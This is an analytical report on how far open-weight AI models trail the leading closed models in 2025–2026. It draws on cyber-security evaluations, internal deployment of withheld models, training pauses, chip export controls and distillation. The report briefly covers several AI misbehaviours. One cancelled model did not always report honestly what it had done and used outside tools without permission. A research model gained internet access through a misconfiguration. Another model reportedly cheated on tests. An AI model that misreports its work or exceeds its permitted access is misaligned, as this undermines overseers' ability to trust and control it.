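Official bodies have tracked the lag more closely in cyber security than in any other field. Their results cover 2025 and 2026, when AI assistance spread through the leading companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, and CAISI has included cyber tasks in its evaluations of Chinese models since 2025. These tests measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software or networks that the testers set up.

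AISI published its first estimates of the lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag in cyber security therefore seems to have shrunk while AI was taking on more of the leading developers' work.

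### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses that a model has to work through by itself. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and counted the steps it completed.

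| | Short tasks | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI's range of four to seven months is slightly too low for V4 Pro on the simulated networks. V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best closed models at cyber tasks.

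AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the security skills for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

The narrowing is clear only on the short tasks, where the lags of four and five months are both below the earlier range of six to ten. On the networks, both models were still at least about seven months behind. AISI ran the 2025 tests internally and has published only the overall range, so outsiders can't compare the two years model by model.

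AISI dates models by their release, so some of the narrowing may reflect the leaders' more frequent releases. Opus 4.6 was about two months old when Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. In early 2025, leading models usually went longer before being surpassed.

Two other groups found lags within AISI's range. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which also implies a lag of four months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus put open models about 5.7 months behind in spring 2026. Lyptus measured the length of the tasks that models can complete, using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. It found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the lag meant that open models could complete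 tasks about half as long as closed models could.

All these lags depend on how much computing each model is allowed. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with a limit of two million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and 10.5-hour tasks with a limit of ten million. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but the open-weight models' tokens were cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. With the same dollar budget, the open-weight models could have made more attempts, which might have shortened the lag on tests where more attempts help.

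### Why the cyber lag can't stand in for the general lag

AISI warns that its results cover only cyber capabilities and do not support inferences about other capabilities. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, for example, found the model four months behind in cyber but six months behind overall. On the ECI, which covers many subjects, it was almost seven months behind.

The open-weight lag on the ECI was longer in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, while AISI's cyber lag was shorter. The cyber lag may have shortened because followers started further behind there. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it was only about a month behind on the ECI, while AISI was finding cyber lags of at least six months. Many cyber tasks are agentic, and the Chinese developers seem to have focused on agentic work later than the leaders did. If so, the cyber lag shortened partly because followers changed what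 they trained their models to do, and the shorter lag is weak evidence of whether they were keeping up in general.

AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives a lag of four to eight months between open and closed models. That figure comes from other organisations' data on general ability, not from AISI's cyber tests, so its similarity to the July 2026 figure of four to seven months is not evidence that the lag barely changed.

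### A shorter lag and a larger lead

The cyber lag narrowed just after the leading models had jumped ahead. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 was released two months later.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. It also couldn't measure the jump precisely, because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that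 AISI used at the time.

The four-month lag is compatible with this jump because it compares GLM-5.2 with a model from before the jump. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 reached the level that closed models had reached in February, but it had not matched any of the gains the leaders made in April. If Anthropic and OpenAI had released nothing in April, AISI would have measured the same lag on the short tasks, even though GLM-5.2 would have been level with the best closed models.

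The lag in months can shrink while the leaders' advantage in task length grows. If followers are eight months behind a frontier whose task length doubles every 4.7 months, the leaders can complete tasks about three and a quarter times as long as the followers can. If the lag falls to five and a half months but the frontier's task length has been doubling every three months, the leaders' tasks are about three and a half times as long. The three-month doubling time is hypothetical, since AISI's tests were too easy to measure the real one, but a speed-up of that size would have been enough to cancel the whole benefit of the shorter lag.

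CAISI's scores for the same models, in percent, give an idea of how large the lead was:

| | ExploitBench | CTF Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. CTF Archive consists of 285 difficult problems of the kind used in security competitions.

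On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 36 points below Mythos Preview, a factor of about five in odds, and 19 points below GPT-5.5. The gap to GPT-5.5 better shows how far GLM-5.2 was behind models that any customer could use, because Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview.

The point gap had widened further when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 later in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2 for Kimi K3, 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 76.2 on average for the leading American models. The best open-weight score had risen by about eight points, but it was now 44 points behind the best closed models. GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the joint test than in CAISI's earlier one, so small differences between these evaluations mean little, but the gap grew by more than three points.

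On "The Last Ones", UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. However, Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts in AISI's latest tests of it. A lag based on a single success will usually be shorter than one based on reliable success, because a weaker model can easily succeed once in ten attempts by luck.

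The July results could not show how long followers would need to match the April jump, because no follower had matched it yet. Followers had needed about four months to reach the level of Opus 4.6, but a larger step might take longer, especially if it depended on methods or compute that they lacked. AISI said its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

### Whether GLM-5.3 matched the April models

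The first serious candidate to match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was GLM-5.3. Z.ai released it on 14 August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

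Their main evidence is another run of ExploitBench that counted only complete exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. On a second, internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none, so GLM-5.3 seems to have passed the level GLM-5.2 had reached in June.

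Anthropic has an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, because it sells closed models and the article argues that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without adequate safeguards. But a company has little to gain commercially from reporting that a free model is about as good as one of its own.

CAISI's estimate is close to Anthropic's result. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and put it around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release. CAISI had also put GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber, so by its estimates the lag stayed the same even though GLM-5.3 had a much larger jump to match.

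Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for the same model, GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's separate index for cyber capabilities, the Cyber ECI, and finds that the model scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Because CAISI and Epoch AI assessed the same model, the difference between four months and six or seven comes from how they measured the lag. Epoch AI's figure therefore does not show that the lag had started to grow again after AISI's estimate of four to seven months in July.

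The starting date could account for most of this difference. Epoch AI published its finding on 16 October, two months after the release of GLM-5.3. Counting back six to seven months from publication gives mid-March to mid-April, close to the launch of Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI counted from October, it agrees with CAISI, and the extra two months are the usual growth of a lag between releases. If it counted from August, its index puts GLM-5.3 at the level leading models had reached in January or February, before the jump, and the two sets of tests conflict. Either way, the figures from July and October don't establish that the lag changed.

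Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports unverified scores from Z.ai that put GLM-5.3 level with Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but about 24 points behind at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%.

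GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is plausible. It is more than double GLM-5.2's score in the official tests, and Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The score is also about three points below the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The gap to the newest American models therefore seems to have shrunk from 44 points in July to about 24 in August, though Z.ai and the two institutes may have run the test differently.

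GLM-5.3 was further behind on attacks with many stages. It completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That gives a lag of roughly eight months, though Irregular describes a similar pattern of progress rather than equal scores. The estimate is consistent with AISI's finding in July that the lag was longer on simulated networks than on short tasks.

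A less reliable report, the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, suggests the opposite. It describes tests by the company Vals on two simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and the best OpenAI model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. The models followed multi-stage instructions, which may be easier than planning a whole attack.

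Irregular also found a problem that affects many cyber tests. In tests where models had to find flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 had often seen the original code in training and could reconstruct it from memory, which contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also recall code this way, and Irregular's results don't show whether followers rely on memory more than leaders do.

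The evidence is strongest for exploit development, where followers probably matched the April jump after about four months, roughly as long as they had needed to match Opus 4.6. If AI assistants helped the leaders produce that jump, they did not lengthen the followers' lag on this kind of task. By September the leaders' models had improved again. In a separate assessment by Irregular, which used somewhat different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten.

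## Unreleased models and delayed releases

Most of the lags above compare released models, but a leading company's researchers may be using something better. The cyber tests are a partial exception because they included Claude Mythos Preview. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release, because the models a company uses today affect which models it can release later, and when. If leading companies were pulling ahead with unreleased models, comparisons of released models would show this late or not at all.

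### Adding the internal lead to the public lag

Suppose a follower releases each model five months after the leader released an equally good one. The leader's researchers start using each model three months before its release, and the follower's researchers start one month before. The follower's researchers then reach each level of ability seven months after the leader's. If a company's internal lead is the time between its researchers' first use of a model and the model's release, then

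internal lag = public lag + leader's internal lead − follower's internal lead

A leader can change the public lag by changing when it releases models. If it starts to hold each model for five months before release instead of three, but builds them no faster, the public lag falls from five months to three while the internal lag stays at seven. If the public lag stayed at five months despite the longer hold, the internal lag would have grown to nine.

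### Four withheld models

Four cases from 2026 give some idea of how long the leaders' internal leads are. The leads in the last column are calculated from the dates, not taken from published estimates. Each lead is measured from when the company is known to have had the model, so the true leads are probably longer.

| Model | Company had it by | Public had a comparable model by | Months to add, at least |
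|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 2 to 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 29 September 2026 | 17 November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | Still unreleased on 6 October 2026 | 0.2 to 1.2 |

Anthropic polled its research staff about Mythos Preview in March. The model's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, called it Anthropic's most capable model and reported "a striking leap" over its predecessor on many benchmarks. Most customers did not get a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, until June.

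These two to three months don't apply to every follower, because a rival may release a comparable model in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and Fable 5 later beat it by only 0.8 points on the ECI. For a follower that matches GPT-5.5 Pro, the public lag starts on 23 April. If Mythos Preview matched GPT-5.5 Pro in March, the internal lead adds 0.8 to 1.7 months to that lag.

Counting from when leaders are known to have had their unreleased models adds almost nothing to Kimi K3's lag. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's ECI score on 5 March, around the time Anthropic is first known to have had Mythos Preview. Any larger increase would depend on how long OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.4 Pro, or something as good, before March. The models that leaders withheld in 2026 will therefore mostly affect lags measured later, once followers reach the same level.

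OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra internally for at least 27 days before releasing it. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out a critical cyber risk from the model and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. The company released the model on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Because some work was paused, OpenAI's researchers probably didn't get the full benefit of those 27 days.

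OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release in late September after the model failed safety and alignment tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* adds that the model was better than earlier ones at complex tasks without human help, but worse at acting as users intended, and that it did not always report honestly what it had done. It also sometimes used outside tools without permission. OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model.

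The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared in October. If no other company passed GPT-6.1 Astra's level in the meantime, the public lag of a follower that later reaches that level will be shorter by the same number of days. But the faults that kept the model from customers would also make it a worse research assistant, so OpenAI may not have gained much from having it.

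The mathematics model's lead is the hardest to estimate. The Next Web reported that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model, the same one behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The dates show only that OpenAI had the model for one to five weeks before the papers came out, and the lead was still growing. A model can also be far ahead in mathematics without being better at the coding and experiments that AI research needs. Epoch AI lists a similar Google system, AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score.

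Some models never reach the public. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the main model in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first "externally released" model to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open the possibility that an internal model reached it earlier.

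### What the pauses did to the lag

When a leading company withholds a finished model, the lag between released models shrinks, but the company's researchers may keep their advantage. A pause in training also delays the company's next model, so followers get closer to its best internal model too, though only because the leader stopped training.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted it two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had also stopped running its frontier models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet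 access, then reviewed these tasks one by one. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of the resumption to 23 October. Until then, anyone studying the lag had reason to think the pause was still on.

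A pause in training at a leading lab can shorten the measured lag. On Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. Suppose OpenAI would have released GPT-6 Astra two weeks earlier, on 20 August, if it hadn't paused training. Astra beat Fable 5.1 on several tests, though not all. If it also scored at least as high on the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 76 days behind. The pause would then have shortened the lag by 12 days without any improvement in Moonshot's model.

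The two pauses total about 25 days. If they delayed OpenAI's later models by the same amount, the company lost about one ECI point at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. The actual delay could be shorter, because other work continued, or longer, because the new security requirements also disrupted research outside the pauses. The frontier may have lost less than OpenAI did, because other companies could still raise it.

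The pauses can explain only part of the narrowing in the second half of 2026. Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier in July, before either pause. The lag on the Progress Index fell by 31 days between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it would still have fallen by 19 days with the 12 days added back.

### What the followers hold back

Followers withhold models too, which makes them look further behind than they are. This matters most when analysts use the open-weight lag to estimate how far behind Chinese developers are, since those developers may sell access to a strong model and publish its weights later or never.

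Where the dates are known, delays in publishing weights have had a small effect on the lag. The planned delay for Kimi K3 was only 11 days. Z.ai also delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

Alibaba's closed models also made little difference to the Chinese lag in early 2026. In Epoch AI's May scores, the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus had 149.1 points, and Kimi K2.5, the best model then marked as open-weight, had 148.2. GPT-5 was the first frontier model to outscore each of them, so Qwen's higher score did not shorten the lag. Qwen 3.6 Max Preview came out on the same day as the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and scored 1.4 points lower.

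Qwen3.7-Max made a larger difference in May. GPT-5.2 Pro had been the first model to pass its level, on 11 December 2025, while Gemini 3 Pro had first passed the level of the best open-weight model on 18 November. If Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, the open-weight lag overstated the Chinese lag by 23 days until Kimi K3 came out. Over the first half of 2026, the Chinese lag averaged only 0.4 months less than the open-weight lag, so closed Chinese models account for at most a small part of the growth in the open-weight lag since 2025.

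These comparisons leave out models that Chinese developers use internally and have not yet offered to anyone. None of the four cases above has a dated Chinese counterpart, so the follower's internal lead in the formula is a guess. If that lead is as long as the leader's, the two cancel out and the public lag is a fair estimate of the internal lag.

### Whether leaders keep models internal for longer

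To establish whether internal leads have lengthened, researchers would need to know, for each leading model over several years, when the company's staff first used it for research and when the public got it or something equally good. They would also need to include models that never came out, because a list of released models leaves out the longest leads. Test scores from the time of first use would help, since a model may improve a lot between its first internal version and its release. The same dates for followers would show whether their internal leads had also changed.

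The little that companies have published doesn't clearly show that release delays have grown longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 in 2023. That is longer than the leads in the table, but those leads are minimums, while OpenAI's figure covers a whole phase of work. Anthropic was still holding three finished models in November 2026. If the oldest dates from July, the company had held it for at least three months.

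It can be unclear whether a developer used a model internally before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says only that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 "appear" to have been used internally before release. OpenAI now gives internal deployment its own chapter in its system cards, including the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But internal use often begins in stages, so a single starting date could mislead. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour and built a system to monitor and stop its tasks before letting more staff use it for programming.

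The time that outside testers had with a model is a partial substitute for how long the company held it before release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the disclosed testing durations, mostly with help from Claude Opus 4.6, and only spot-checked them. Many companies disclosed no duration, so the collection may not be representative. A company also has a model before testers do, and it can lengthen testing by giving them access earlier, without delaying the release.

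Developers can release models more often without shortening their internal leads. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted flagship releases from seven developers and found that the average time between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025. The 24 releases in 2025 come to about one every three and a half months per developer. A developer could keep that pace and still use each model internally for six months before release, if it worked on several at once.

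Companies have reasons both to release models quickly and to withhold them. Willison (2026) relays an argument that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. But in *AI Researchers' Views*, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant suggested that companies would keep their best model internal and use it to train cheaper ones for sale, partly because competitors could distil the best model if it were public.

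## Other causes that move the lag

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, open-weight models were two to three months further behind in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. AI was taking on more of the leaders' work over that time, but any of several other changes could have moved the lag even if AI had not helped anyone's research. Chinese developers ran short of chips. American companies accused them of training on American models' answers and began to block them. Reasoning methods had spread from one company to the whole industry.

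### Computing power and export controls

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that compute matters most for competing at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, so a company short of chips tests fewer ideas and also trains smaller models.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can still match the leader's current model later, because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling and the follower keeps adding chips. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of g each year, and both companies' compute grows by a factor of k each year. If new methods reach everyone at the same time, the follower's lag in years is

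log R / log (g × k)

A constant compute gap therefore gives a constant time lag, and widening the gap from ten times the compute to a hundred times only doubles the lag.

A chip shortage can explain why Chinese models are behind, but it can explain why they fell further behind in 2025 only if it got worse. Ho says the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, and weakly guesses that the gap in total compute has stayed about the same. Compute estimates for single models are rough. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's o1 at ten times that, but the o1 figure is a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. Epoch AI also compares trends in the ten models with the most training compute inside and outside China, but these can mislead because the models that used the most compute are not always the best.

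A clearer sign that chips slowed a follower comes from August 2025. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The delay fits well with the growth of the lag in the second half of that year, after DeepSeek had set the open-weight record on the ECI in January and again in May. But Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, so American export controls were not the only reason for the delay.

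The shortage seems to have continued. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, cites engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba who said that research had repeatedly slowed over the previous year, partly for lack of compute. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July. The engineers are anonymous and gave no figure for the slowdown, but they work at three of the most important followers and described the period when the lag was longer.

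### Rented chips and the nine-month lag

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers got around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries, especially Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

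Access to these chips tightened in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Nvidia, which makes most of them, had already told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to customers who aren't Chinese. That limit didn't affect existing contracts. On 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies anywhere outside the United States. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Moonshot had been discussing clusters of at least 8,000 newer chips in Europe, so the threshold is far below what a leading developer needs.

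Operators already renting out chips have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Nvidia also halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, describes data centres in the region looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% after the end of October, but this is weak evidence of the rule's effect because prices had already begun to fall during October.

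None of this can explain why the lag grew in 2025 or early 2026, because the effects will show in later models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes the first signs. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That could delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. Reuters attributes all of these dates to unnamed people.

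Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested soon afterwards that the lag could reach nine months, but this is a guess about the future, not a measurement. The article takes Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and says that this would grow to "an estimated nine months" if distillation became harder still, without saying who made the estimate or how. It cites Reuters for Z.ai's delay, Bloomberg for the unused chips in Asia, and The Information only for DeepSeek's difficulties with distillation. The Reuters and Bloomberg reports don't mention a nine-month lag.

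The guess has some basis. If a follower is four months behind on each release day, doubling the time between its releases from six months to twelve raises its average lag from seven months to ten. But Moonshot depends unusually heavily on rented chips, and other Chinese developers would release models in the meantime. For China as a whole, losing a quarter of its compute would widen a tenfold compute gap to about thirteenfold. By the formula above, that would lengthen the lag by an eighth, so a six-month lag would become less than seven. China would have to lose over two-thirds of its compute for this effect alone to lengthen the lag to nine months.

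Tom's Hardware also cites the Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The same Kimi model had scored 55 in October, which means much of its apparent decline comes from another revision of the index.

### Distillation

A developer that distils a stronger model sends it many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities the stronger model assigns to every possible next word, but outsiders usually see only the words it outputs. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a small example from a Reuters review of Chinese documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples in two languages for training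 an Alibaba model.

Besides a stronger model's answers, a developer can collect the reasoning behind them, tasks the model makes up for a weaker model to practise on, and its grades for the weaker model's attempts. The grades give the developer the reward signal it needs for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's own models give an idea of how much ability passes over. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Ho compares the results:

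| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small models kept most of R1's score in mathematics but much less of its score on GPQA's science questions, where guessing would earn about 25%. Distillation can therefore make a follower look closer to the leader on some tests than it is in general, which may partly explain why the lag is longer on private tests.

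American companies began to accuse Chinese developers of distillation in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI said that month that it was reviewing whether DeepSeek had improperly distilled OpenAI's models. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* quotes Naveen Rao, of the American company Databricks, who called learning from rivals "par for the course" in the industry. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI was telling Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work.

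In the most detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, as Ho assumes, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the smaller models. MiniMax and Moonshot could therefore have collected far more than enough to make a difference, but the amount DeepSeek allegedly collected from Claude was small.

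When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If followers can start learning from a new model within a day of its release, distillation should shorten the lag as well as make training cheaper.

Chinese developers have said little about distillation, and have mostly denied it. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models that were allegedly distilled, and Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls, so both have an interest in making distillation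 look important.

A later allegation concerns two October 2026 models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays a report by The Information that both relied heavily on outputs from Astra, which OpenAI had released only about six weeks earlier. If the report is right, the companies must have used the outputs late in training, when a developer can still add skills quickly. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no one has published logs or training data to support the claim.

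### Defences against distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic described systems that look for signs of distillation in its traffic, such as thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. It also tightened checks on educational and research accounts, shared what it learned with other companies, and began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. In October it reported that newer measures had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%.

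That figure covers only Claude and comes from the company that built the defences. According to IBTimes UK, the restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they reportedly found looser. The Business Times reports that Moonshot then turned to models from Google and Meta as OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to use. A 99% cut at one company could therefore have meant a much smaller loss for the followers.

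Still, one of Reuters' sources partly blames the defences for GLM-5.5's delay, and another says they slowed Moonshot. The slowdown had not yet shown up in the lag by October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the Progress Index, a shorter lag than Kimi K3's in July.

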